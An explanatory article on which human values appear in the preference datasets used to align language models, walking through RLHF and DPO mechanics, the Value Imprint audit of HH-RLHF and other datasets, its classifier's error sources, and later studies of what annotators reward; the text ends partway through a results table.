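# Which human values dominate the preference data used to align language models, and why the skew matters

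## What preference data is and where values can enter it

Developers train language models partly on preference data, which records a person's choice of the better of two answers to the same request. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) sorted the conversations in three public training datasets by the human value each one expressed. It found that most concern finding information or gaining knowledge, while few concern well-being, justice or rights.

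Preference data is used late in training. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then continue a document but cannot reliably answer a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest version September 2026) divides the training that follows into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. Preference training then moves it towards responses that people like better, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The newest kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. RLHF dominated this later stage of training in early 2023 and is now one part of it. Lambert describes preference training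 as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, so one would expect human values to enter here.

### One comparison

The basic unit of preference data is the preference comparison, which records a prompt, two candidate responses, and a label showing which response an annotator chose. In an example from Lambert, someone tells a chatbot that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply bluntly tells them that they'll be fine and should practise the slides and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges that this sounds stressful, suggests a single practice run, and puts rest ahead of cramming. If an annotator picks the warmer reply, the label marks it as the chosen response and the blunt one as the rejected response.

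The record does not include the reason for the choice, which may have been warmth, length, or the practical suggestion. Lambert points out that "chosen" is also a relative term, since the chosen response only has to be preferred to the alternative shown. Both responses may be wrong, and the label can still be useful for training.

Real datasets have complications that an auditor has to know about. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its HH-RLHF dataset. Crowdworkers wrote messages to a model, read two replies at each turn and picked one to continue the conversation. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The workers also marked how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so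 a mild preference that was kept counts as much as a strong one. In roughly a quarter of the comparisons, the workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so anyone who works from the raw choices has to reverse those labels.

### How comparisons train a model

People disagree about which response is better. Bai and colleagues found that researchers at Anthropic agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The usual method therefore treats each label as evidence about a probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ depends on the gap between their scores:

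$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

A reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, estimates these scores. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order affect training most.

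In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes responses to a stock of prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, in the classic recipe proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Reward models are easy to fool with unfamiliar text, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model $\pi$ drifts from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

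$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) replace the reward model's score with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$.

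This mathematics uses only the difference between two responses' scores, which matters a good deal for an audit. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal model. If every prompt in a dataset concerned animal rights, for example, whatever the subject added to one response's score it would also add to the other's, and the two amounts would cancel. The comparisons would teach a model which answers about animal rights people prefer, but not whether animal rights matter more than cookery.

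The subject matter of a dataset still matters. Bai and colleagues vouch for their reward models' scores only on text that resembles the training comparisons, and they show one model giving a higher score to a polished but inaccurate answer of a kind absent from its training data. A reward model trained on few comparisons about justice has little basis for scoring answers on that subject. In SFT, nothing cancels, because the model imitates the text of the responses. The two methods can also be combined. When the model that produced the responses is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first train their starting model to imitate the chosen responses.

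### Where a value can enter

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, break the making of a preference dataset into three steps. With $\ell$ for the label, the probability of any one comparison is a product:

$$\Pr(x, y_A, y_B, \ell) = \underbrace{\Pr(x)}_{\text{prompts}} \cdot \underbrace{\Pr(y_A, y_B \mid x)}_{\text{responses}} \cdot \underbrace{\Pr(\ell \mid x, y_A, y_B)}_{\text{labels}}$$

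Somebody writes a prompt, language models usually generate the candidate responses, and a person usually labels them. Each step works only with what the earlier steps produced, so later steps can't restore what an earlier one left out.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One possible reply expresses hope that the love and support of the user's faith will bring strength. Another says that healing takes time.

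If a collection consists of trivia and programming questions, it contains no messages about grief, so none of its comparisons bear on how to console someone. Adding such messages fixes this, but if they don't mention religion, they don't by themselves bring it into the comparisons.

Whether religious values enter preference data depends on the candidate responses. If the model generates two secular responses, annotators can still choose between them on tone or length, but a devout annotator cannot express a preference for a religious one. Collecting more labels on such pairs would not help, and the omission is hard to spot from the annotations because the labels would look normal.

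When both kinds of reply are available, the outcome depends on who is choosing. If 70% of annotators pick the secular reply, a reward model that fits this pair exactly will score it higher by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. With an even split the gap is zero, even if every annotator felt strongly. The next step can turn a majority into near unanimity. At the optimum of the training objective above, the odds of one reply against the other change by a factor of $e^{0.85/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that initially gave the two replies equally often would give the religious one only about once in 4,800 times. Actual training may not reach that optimum, but the arithmetic shows why a value can be present in the labels of a sizeable minority and almost absent from the finished model.

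### The datasets that recur

Six collections, including the four described here, supply most of the public evidence. Zhang and colleagues count about 169,000 comparisons from 115 annotators in HH-RLHF. WebGPT Comparisons, which OpenAI released with *WebGPT* (2021), contains 19,578 pairs of answers to factual and other questions, with the web quotations supporting each answer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) draws on 1,500 English-speaking participants from many countries, concentrates on controversial and value-laden subjects, and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Community Alignment, collected by Zhang and colleagues, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

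LMArena is a public website where visitors compare two models without knowing which they are. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported over 240,000 votes in *Chatbot Arena*, and the total had passed 3 million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Unlike the others, UltraFeedback gets its labels from a machine. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score about 256,000 responses to 64,000 instructions.

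| Dataset | Source of the prompts | Source of the responses | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, who ask for help or try to provoke harm | Mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters | The same crowdworkers |
| WebGPT Comparisons | Existing sets of questions | A model or a person, writing from web quotations | Human annotators, on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| PRISM | Participants | 21 models, sampled independently | The same participants |
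| Community Alignment | Partly the researchers, partly the annotators | One model, with instructions to represent diverse values | Annotators, who choose one response out of four |
| LMArena | Visitors to the site | Two models that the platform draws | The same visitors, who may also declare a tie or reject both |
| UltraFeedback | Six existing instruction collections | Four models from a pool of 17 | GPT-4, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness |

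In HH-RLHF, PRISM and LMArena, the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses. Changing the annotators therefore changes both the topics and the judgments, which makes it hard to tell which of the two affected a result. Community Alignment partly separates them, because at least ten annotators judged responses to each of 2,582 shared prompts.

None of this shows what is in the leading companies' own preference data, which they treat as a competitive advantage. Outsiders don't know how these companies balance human labels against AI labels. Lambert also knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose makers have released all the human preference data behind it and the methods used to collect it.

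### Three meanings of "the values in the data"

Lambert notes that "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning and a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment. Even in the moral sense, "the values in a dataset" may mean what its conversations are about, what the two responses in each comparison differ on, or what the annotators reward.

Obi and colleagues gave each exchange one label based on its subject. In one HH-RLHF exchange, a user asks why hitting a dog is worse than hitting a PlayStation, and the assistant answers that hurting dogs is illegal. This counts as Justice and Human/Animal Rights. Because the label describes the subject, the response can violate the value named in the label. In an exchange labeled Civility and Tolerance, the user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen response proposes redefining the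 word "woman". Counting that exchange raises the share of civility in the dataset, but it is hardly evidence that the annotators rewarded civility. The rejected response may have been worse, however.

Researchers can study how the two responses in a comparison differ before anyone labels which is better. Movva and colleagues call a feature a measurable preference if it varies between the two responses. If the responses in every comparison are either both secular or both traditional, the dataset cannot show which people prefer, even if it contains many of each. A comparison can also bear on a value that the prompt doesn't suggest. For example, when a user asks for travel tips, one response may stress environmentally friendly options while the other ignores them.

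Only the labels show what annotators reward. Movva and colleagues call a feature an expressed preference if it predicts which response wins. They acknowledge that this does not prove the feature caused the choice, since it may only accompany whatever the annotator noticed. A model can still learn that feature. Annotators for different datasets can also judge the same subject differently. When requests are unethical, HH-RLHF annotators tend to favour responses that deflect them, while LMArena voters tend to vote against refusals.

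A dataset may therefore favour information over justice in what its responses discuss but not in which responses its labels reward, so a claim about one needs further evidence before it can support a claim about the other. The text of one response is enough to establish its subject. Establishing how two responses differ requires both texts, and establishing what is rewarded also requires the label.

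## Counting the values in a dataset

To count the subjects of exchanges, Obi and colleagues built a list of values from academic journals, labelled a sample of exchanges by hand, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran it over three whole datasets. Mistakes at one stage carry over into the next, so the final percentages depend on some early decisions that are easy to overlook.

### Where the seven categories came from

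On 31 October 2023, the team searched nine journals for the phrase "human value". Most were philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, though the largest batch of articles came from *Science, Technology, & Human Values*. The team collected 2,361 articles and removed 35 duplicates, 158 articles they could not open and 425 items that were not research articles. They then dropped 1,623 articles that they judged did not discuss values in a way relevant to AI, which left 120.

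They gave each remaining article one label for its dominant value, then grouped similar labels, placing fairness, rights and equity under justice. This produced seven categories, each containing a list of narrower values. The category names can be misleading, since Wisdom/Knowledge, for example, includes creativity and craftsmanship, so a request for a poem could count towards it.

The number of articles cited for a category has little to do with the category's size in the data. Obi and colleagues cite the most articles, 33, for Justice/Human & Animal Rights and the fewest, seven, for Information Seeking. Those seven are weak support for calling a request for information a human value. Four of them concern utilitarian or consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, and the narrower values under Information Seeking are efficiency, desire fulfilment and interest achievement.

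The category makes more sense as a description of what people do with chatbots. Obi and colleagues say in its definition that it was the most common category in the data, so they must have finalized the wording after reading the exchanges. Researchers often adjust a coding scheme to their material, but this adjustment means that the seven categories are partly a product of the dataset they describe.

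The boundaries between some categories are unclear. Obi and colleagues list privacy under Duty/Accountability but treat respect for privacy as part of justice when they describe their results. They also list diligence under Wisdom/Knowledge but treat it as part of duty in the results. Anyone repeating the count would first have to decide where such values belong.

### Labelling by hand

Five researchers at Purdue University did the labelling. Four had graduate-level education in fields such as ethics, computer science and design, and the fifth was an undergraduate. They came from India, the United States, Nigeria and Pakistan. After several rounds of practice and discussion, all five labelled the same 200 items independently. Their score on Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.85. The formula is

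$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is how often annotators disagree and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree if they handed out the same mix of labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. If the 200 items had the same mix of categories as the full sample, random labels would differ about 75% of the time. A score of 0.85 then implies that two annotators differed on about 11% of the items.

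That is high agreement for a judgment about values. It shows that people who have discussed the scheme at length can apply it consistently, but people new to it might label the same items differently. The test also includes few examples of the rarer categories. If the mix of values is the same, only about six of the 200 items would concern justice, and about a dozen each would concern empathy and well-being.

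The team then divided the work and met regularly to compare notes and resolve difficult cases. They labelled 6,501 randomly chosen items from HH-RLHF. Each item is a conversation that ends in one of the two candidate responses.

| Category | Items | Share | An exchange with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Seeking | 2,403 | 36.96% | A user needs a flu vaccination and asks for "the closest place" to get one |
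| Wisdom/Knowledge | 1,999 | 30.75% | A user asks which branch of the military "has the most personnel" |
| Duty/Accountability | 619 | 9.52% | "I want to rob my dentist when he comes out of work"; the assistant calls this a crime |
| Civility/Tolerance | 495 | 7.61% | A user likens Latinos to rats and asks what other animals they resemble; the assistant declines |
| Empathy & Helpfulness | 396 | 6.09% | A user with "anxiety issues" wants to feel more comfortable around people |
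| Well-being/Peace | 386 | 5.94% | "What is the fastest way that I can lose ten pounds?" |
| Justice/Human & Animal Rights | 203 | 3.12% | "How can I go about purchasing a slave to do my bidding?"; the assistant asks if the user is sure |

The two information categories together contain 4,402 items, or 67.7%. The four prosocial and civic categories (civility, empathy, well-being and justice) contain 1,480, or 22.8%, and duty makes up the rest. The labels are a larger source of uncertainty than the random sampling, which gives a 95% margin of error of only about 1.1 percentage points for the information total and 0.4 for justice.

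### What a single label hides

Almost every message to a chatbot asks for something, and many requests also touch on another value. The question about a flu vaccination concerns health, which Obi and colleagues place under Well-being/Peace. The question about losing ten pounds asks for practical information to use right away, which fits their definition of Information Seeking. An annotator could defend swapping the two labels. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that an exchange often involves several values and that choosing the dominant one is subjective.

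Because each item gets only one label, counting it under one value keeps it out of the count for every other. Suppose a tenth of the 4,402 information items also had something to do with health, comfort or safety. If annotators could give two labels, Well-being/Peace would grow from 386 items to 826, or from 5.9% to 12.7%, and the information count would stay the same. The 67.7% for information is best read as the share of exchanges in which no other value stood out more, and many of those exchanges may still matter to someone's well-being.

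The ranking also depends on how finely the list divides values. Merging justice with civility would produce a category of 698 items, or 10.7%, enough for third place. Obi and colleagues describe personal, professional, navigational and practical kinds of Information Seeking, and counting these separately would split the largest category. Justice therefore ranks as the rarest value partly because of how the list is divided. The overall skew is more robust, since all five other categories together reach only 32.3%.

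The two information categories are especially hard to tell apart. Information Seeking is meant to cover immediate practical use and Wisdom/Knowledge deeper understanding, yet the published example of Wisdom/Knowledge is a trivia question about the armed forces. It makes sense to report the two together, since annotators could easily confuse them.

### From a sample to whole datasets

To label the rest of the data, Obi and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often adapt for sorting text. They used 80% of the hand-labelled items for training and 20% for testing. A classifier can achieve a good overall score while performing poorly on rare categories, so they gave errors on those categories more weight and showed the model rare examples more often during training. Under the usual weighting formula, an error on a justice item counts about 12 times as much as an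 error on an Information Seeking item.

On the test items, the classifier reproduced the human label 80% of the time. Always answering "Information Seeking" would have been right about 37% of the time. To see how it did on each category, the team used the F1 score. This combines precision, the share of items given a label that deserve it, with recall, the share of deserving items that receive it. If $TP$ is the number of items that deserve the label and receive it, then

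$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{(\text{items given the label}) + (\text{items that deserve it})}$$

Obi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.88 for justice and between 0.81 and 0.83 for duty, civility and the two information categories, but only 0.63 for empathy and 0.65 for well-being. They attribute the low scores to a shortage of examples, but that can't be the whole explanation, because justice had about half as many examples and the highest score. Overlap between categories seems a likelier cause. Words like "slave" make some justice exchanges easy to spot, whereas a question about anxiety or weight loss looks much like any other request for advice.

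The average F1, weighted by how common each category is, is 0.802. This average is almost useless for judging rare categories, because a classifier that missed every justice item but did equally well on everything else would still score about 0.77.

Obi and colleagues then ran the classifier on three datasets. For HH-RLHF, they counted the chosen and rejected responses separately, so 169,352 comparisons became 338,704 items. For WebGPT Comparisons, they used each question with only the first of its two answers. The third dataset, Alpaca GPT-4-LLM, contains 52,002 instructions with answers.

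| Dataset | Wisdom/Knowledge | Information Seeking | The two together | Justice | The other four categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, chosen | 33.84% | 31.71% | 65.55% | 1.76% | 32.69% |
| HH-RLHF, rejected | 33.71% | 31.82% | 65.53% | 1.76% | 32.71% |
| WebGPT Comparisons | 78.17% | 5.67% | 83.84% | 0.04% | 16.12% |
| Alpaca GPT-4-LLM | 66.56% | 26.45% | 93.01% | 0.17% | 6.82% |

Information values lead in all three datasets, but some of the datasets are better evidence about preference data than others. GPT-4 wrote the answers in Alpaca GPT-4-LLM, and the audited file has one answer per instruction, with no rejected alternative and no human choice. Developers use such data for supervised fine-tuning. WebGPT Comparisons does contain human preferences, but OpenAI built it to train a model that answers questions, so a high information share is expected. HH-RLHF is the only general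 collection of human comparisons in the audit, but its chosen and rejected responses have nearly identical shares, so the count doesn't show which values annotators preferred.

All three datasets are also public and fairly old. In The Next Web's *Research shows AI datasets have human values blind spots* (2025), Ike Obi acknowledges that the companies may no longer use these versions.

### How far to trust the classifier

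The team checked 500 of the classifier's labels by hand and judged 84% of them correct, which is enough to support the main finding. If the same error rate held for HH-RLHF, and every error were an exchange wrongly counted under information, the information share would fall from about 66% to about 50%. It would still be several times larger than any other category in the hand-labelled sample.

The classifier received at most 128 tokens of each item, around a hundred words of English. Each HH-RLHF item puts the candidate response at the end of the conversation, and software that shortens text normally keeps the beginning. In a long conversation, the classifier would therefore have labelled the opening request without receiving the response. A chat that began with a recipe and ended with a confession of loneliness would probably count as Information Seeking. Truncation also helps to explain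 why the chosen and rejected columns look alike, because the two inputs would be identical for long conversations.

Small errors matter far more for rare categories. If $\pi$ is the true share of a category, $R$ the classifier's recall and $f$ the fraction of other items that it wrongly adds, the share it reports is

$$q = \pi R + (1-\pi) f$$

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 exchanges concern justice. A classifier correctly labels 900 of them but also mislabels 1% of the other 99,000, or 990 exchanges, as justice. It therefore reports 1,890 justice exchanges, or 1.89% of the total, which is nearly double the true 1%, even though it classified 98.9% of all exchanges correctly. With the same error rates, a category that covered 65% of the data would be reported as about 59%, which is too low by only about a tenth.

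Solving for the true share gives $\pi = (q-f)/(R-f)$. The classifier put 1.76% of HH-RLHF under justice. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the true share would be 0.85%. If the false-positive rate were only 0.1%, it would be 1.85%. Telling these apart requires knowing the false-positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, and the check of 500 labels can't measure it that precisely. If the team drew those labels at random from the three datasets, only about seven would have been justice labels. A more useful check would sample a few hundred items with the justice label and a much larger number without it.

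The published justice figures also conflict with one another. Human annotators put the share at 3.12% in a random sample of HH-RLHF, and the classifier put it at 1.76% in the full dataset, which is 44% lower. Chance can't account for this, because the sample's margin of error runs only from about 2.7% to 3.5%. Nor can the classifier's test score. If 3.12% of items deserve the label and 1.76% receive it, then even with no false positives the F1 score can't exceed

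$$\frac{2 \times 1.76}{1.76 + 3.12} = 0.72$$

The reported score is 0.88, so either the hand-labelled sample contained a larger share of justice items than the full dataset does, or the classifier did worse on the full dataset than on its test. The drop is especially odd because the extra weight on rare categories should have pushed the classifier towards applying the justice label too often. Cutting the text short doesn't explain the drop, because the test items were cut in the same way.

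The test score may have been too high. The test portion held only about 41 justice items. Obi and colleagues also chose the final version of the classifier by its performance on validation data, but they describe only a training portion and a test portion. If they used the test portion for validation, the scores would be somewhat inflated.

Whatever the cause, 3.12% is the better estimate for HH-RLHF because it comes from labels that people assigned directly. The other two datasets have no hand labels, but the broad conclusion still holds. Even if the classifier had missed nine out of every ten justice items in WebGPT Comparisons, the true share would be only 0.4%.

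Obi and colleagues ask readers to treat the classifier's output as a guide to better data collection, not as an absolute measurement. They also warn that the taxonomy won't work for specialised preference data about code or mathematics. Those warnings matter because other researchers have started to build on the scheme. *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)* (2025) lists all seven categories as dimensions for comparing trained models in an audit. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, use the published HH-RLHF labels to group comparisons by value before predicting which response people prefer, so mistakes in those labels carry over into the groups.

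### Schwartz's values as an alternative

Another auditor might start from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of basic human values, which describes ten broad motivations that researchers have found across cultures. Information seeking is not among the ten, which *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) lists as achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism.

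The nearest match to Wisdom/Knowledge is self-direction, which covers independent thought, creating and exploring. A more detailed version of the scheme, which *EAVIT* (2025) reproduces, separates self-direction in thought from self-direction in action and puts curiosity and discovery under thought. Many of the Wisdom/Knowledge items could go there. But that version was made for labelling arguments, so the label applies to arguments *in favour of* curiosity. Someone who asks which branch of the military is largest is being curious without arguing that curiosity is good, so a strict annotator might say the exchange expresses no value.

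Practical questions fit even less well. The flu vaccination might count as security, which includes one's own safety, but a question about booking a flight has no obvious place. Universalism covers tolerance and the welfare of all people and of nature, so it would include much of what Obi and colleagues divide between civility and justice. Counting the same conversations with Schwartz's values could easily put universalism near the top and leave many exchanges without a value label.

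Schwartz's scheme would also pick up values that the seven categories miss, such as tradition, which means respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion. If a user wrote about a loss, a religious reply and a secular one would probably both count as Empathy & Helpfulness, so the audit could not show that a dataset lacked religious replies. Obi and colleagues accept that their taxonomy is mainly Western, because of the journals they searched, and that the conversations in the three datasets are too. They expect that the classifier may do worse on preferences from elsewhere, and that a different taxonomy would lead to a different reading of the same data.

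They still prefer their own list for this job because, they argue, Schwartz's values describe people's general motives and don't translate easily into things an AI system does. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*. Psychologists measure Schwartz's values by asking people how far they agree with statements about what they want from life. This assumes the respondent has stable preferences about the world, which are hard to infer from a chatbot's reply.

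Labelling text with Schwartz's scheme is feasible. Parappan and Henao did it for ValuePrism, a collection of everyday moral situations with written reasons for supporting or opposing an action. A language model rated how important each of the ten values was to each judgment, from 1 to 5, and a judgment received every value that scored at least 4, so it could have several values or none. Ten psychologists then checked 3,000 of the assigned labels and accepted 95%. That figure probably overstates how well the method works. The texts state their moral reasons outright, which ordinary chats rarely do, and the psychologists checked only the values the model had assigned, so they could not find any it had missed.

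A third approach is to derive the categories from conversations instead of starting with a list. *Values in the Wild* (2025) describes 3,307 distinct values in the responses of Anthropic's model Claude to real users, grouped into practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal values. The practical and epistemic groups dominate, even though few established frameworks for human values include epistemic values. These conversations were not preference data, but they suggest that the tilt toward information isn't just a result of the seven categories. Each of Schwartz's values has some equivalent in the collection, but his scheme mostly lacks categories for information values, so it could show little of this tilt.

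The audit is good evidence that most exchanges in HH-RLHF are about getting information. Whether that makes information a value in the data, in the same sense as justice, depends on a choice the auditor made before counting.

### Later studies

More recent studies have used other methods to examine the values or subjects in preference data. None repeats the original audit, and each lacks something needed for a direct comparison.

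Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sorted exchanges by the kind of claim the user makes, such as a factual claim, a moral or interpersonal claim, or a claim about the user's own work. They were studying whether people reward agreement, so they kept only exchanges that contain a claim. From samples of up to 50,000 per dataset, they kept 18,060 in HH-RLHF, 12,759 in Chatbot Arena and 10,964 in Community Alignment. The mix of content differed across datasets, so the balance in HH-RLHF need not hold for other preference data. The method drops plain questions, though, which probably make up much of what Obi and colleagues counted under information.

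Arora and colleagues used a larger pool made up of HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They had a language model name the values each response expressed, without giving it a fixed list or limiting it to one value per response. They then chose 15 values and, for each, counted the comparisons in which exactly one of the two responses expressed it.

| Value | Comparisons | Labels that human annotators confirmed |
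|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 38% |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 84% |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 73% |
| Fairness | 12,418 | 69% |
| Privacy | 6,425 | 77% |
| Justice | 3,590 | 79% |

Justice is rare here too, appearing in about one comparison for every 19 that involve empathy. But fairness is more than three times as common as justice, and Obi and colleagues would have put both in the same category. This count can't test the claim that information dominates, because Arora and colleagues deliberately left practical and epistemic values out of their selection. The count also omits every comparison in which both responses expressed a given value, so it doesn't measure how common that value is overall.

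Empathy unexpectedly ranks first by a wide margin, after ranking fifth of seven in the original audit. Part of the difference is that Obi and colleagues looked for the main value of an exchange, whereas Arora and colleagues looked for any value in the response, so a sympathetic opening line could be enough to count as empathy. Labelling errors explain another part, since human annotators confirmed only 38% of the empathy labels they checked. Scaling the counts by the confirmation rates reduces empathy to roughly 25,000 comparisons, just behind honesty at 26,000, and lowers the ratio of empathy to justice from 19 to about 9. This correction is rough because it removes false labels but can't add the ones the model missed.

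Arora and colleagues suspect that people overlook empathy because they expect it of every chatbot and notice it only when a response goes further than usual. Their annotators often disagreed. For 46% of the examples, the labels from the three annotators had no value in common. Given this disagreement, the agreement of 0.85 in the original audit seems to be the result of long discussion and a rule that each item has one main value, so it would be unwise to expect the same from annotators with only a page of instructions.

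*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) compares the themes in HelpSteer2 annotators' reasons for their choices with the themes in PRISM participants' general statements about how AI should behave. The participants made these statements before they had used any of the models. Tone, fairness and safety came up much more often in the general statements. The annotators' reasons were mostly about whether a response was direct, correct and helpful.

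This fits the original audit, in which civic values were rare, but the two groups were answering different questions. Someone explaining why one answer about spreadsheets is better than another has no reason to mention fairness. Bell and colleagues add that a principle rarely comes up in such comparisons if the model already follows it, because annotators find nothing to object to in either response. Annotators who seldom mention fairness may therefore care a great deal about it but have seen nothing unfair.

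## Finding out what annotators reward

In HH-RLHF, Obi and colleagues found almost the same mix of values in the chosen column as in the rejected one. This kind of count could hardly have detected a preference between values, however strong, so the result doesn't show that the annotators had none.

### Why the two columns match

Each HH-RLHF comparison pairs two versions of a conversation that differ only in the assistant's last reply. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) includes one in which a user asks how much alcohol they can drink, says they plan to drink a lot on most days, and adds that they feel much better drunk. In the chosen reply, the assistant suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead. In the rejected reply, it says it is glad that the user enjoys drinking and asks how they feel without it.

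The annotator picked the reply that showed more concern for the user's health. Sorting the replies by subject would probably put both under Well-being/Peace, since both are about drinking. That category would then gain one count for the preferred reply and one for the rejected reply, so the totals wouldn't show the annotator's preference.

More generally, let $n_+$ be the number of comparisons in which only the chosen text has a given label, and $n_-$ the number in which only the rejected text has it. With $N$ comparisons in total, the two columns differ by

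$$\frac{n_+ - n_-}{N}$$

For Wisdom/Knowledge, the difference of 0.13 percentage points means that $n_+$ exceeds $n_-$ by about 220 out of 169,352 comparisons. The label could have changed in only those 220 comparisons, or in 10,220 one way and 10,000 the other. An auditor should therefore report $n_+$ and $n_-$ separately. The auditor should also label what each final reply does, not what the whole conversation is about.

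The same problem can affect simpler measurements. Oprea and Bâra report that chosen texts average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The two replies about alcohol are only about 275 and 110 characters long, so these averages probably cover whole conversations. Oprea and Bâra also find refusals in 72–73% of both chosen and rejected texts, and conclude that refusing makes little difference to what people prefer. But if an apology earlier in the conversation counts as a refusal, it counts in both the chosen and the rejected text, regardless of the final reply.

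### Comparing the responses directly

Movva and colleagues developed a three-step method that works on the difference between the two responses. Only the last step uses the annotators' labels.

The researchers first turn each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other, which largely cancels what the responses have in common. The individual numbers in the result are hard to interpret, so they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each difference from a few features. They allow 32 features per dataset and call these the dataset's measurable preferences. About four are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive if response A has more of some quality and negative if response B has more of it.

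Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what sets the responses apart, for example "uses emojis". Another model then reads 300 new pairs and judges which response in each fits the description better. If its judgments don't correlate significantly with the feature, the researchers drop the feature. About 20 of the 32 features remain in an average dataset. The average correlation is only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough, and Movva and colleagues advise reading examples before relying on them.

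Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the annotators' choices:

$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Annotators often favour longer responses, so without $\ell$ in the equation, any feature that is common in long responses would seem more popular with annotators than it is.

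Movva and colleagues report the result as a change in win rate, which is how often response A wins when it has the feature minus how often it wins when B has the feature. If a response with the feature beats one without it with probability $w$, the change is $w - (1-w) = 2w - 1$. A change of −34 points therefore means that responses with the feature win about 33% of the time, not the 16% found by subtracting 34 from 50.

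The equation adjusts for length but not for the other features, so it may attribute the same effect to two features that often occur together. To check for this, the researchers entered the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into a single regression per dataset. Of the 50 features, 47 still predicted the choices, although their effects may have been smaller.

The researchers also removed non-English conversations and questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. This probably excluded much of the trivia that Obi and colleagues counted under Wisdom/Knowledge, so the results mostly describe what people reward when there is no single right answer.

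### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested how much of the annotators' behaviour the features capture by using the features to predict which response annotators preferred. They scored the predictions by AUC, on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

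The results vary a lot between datasets. On LMArena, the features did almost as well as the reward model, scoring 0.700 against 0.716. On HH-RLHF, they scored 0.587 against 0.789, which is 30% of the reward model's improvement over chance. One reason may be that the method ignores the prompt. When the researchers gave a predictor information about how each response relates to its prompt, its score on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

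Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose a response, which allowed another test. For 60.4% of 5,000 explanations, a language model judged that the annotator mentioned at least one of the four features active in that pair. One annotator, for example, picked a cycling route because the list format made it easier to read, and the strongest feature in that pair was the use of a list. The rate was still 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random inactive features, so many of the matches must be coincidences. Three outside machine learning researchers also reviewed the 47 features that passed the joint regression. By their median ratings, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer.

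### What each dataset rewards

The table gives some of the larger effects. The last column is the win rate each change implies against a response of the same length without the feature.

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 60% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 35% |
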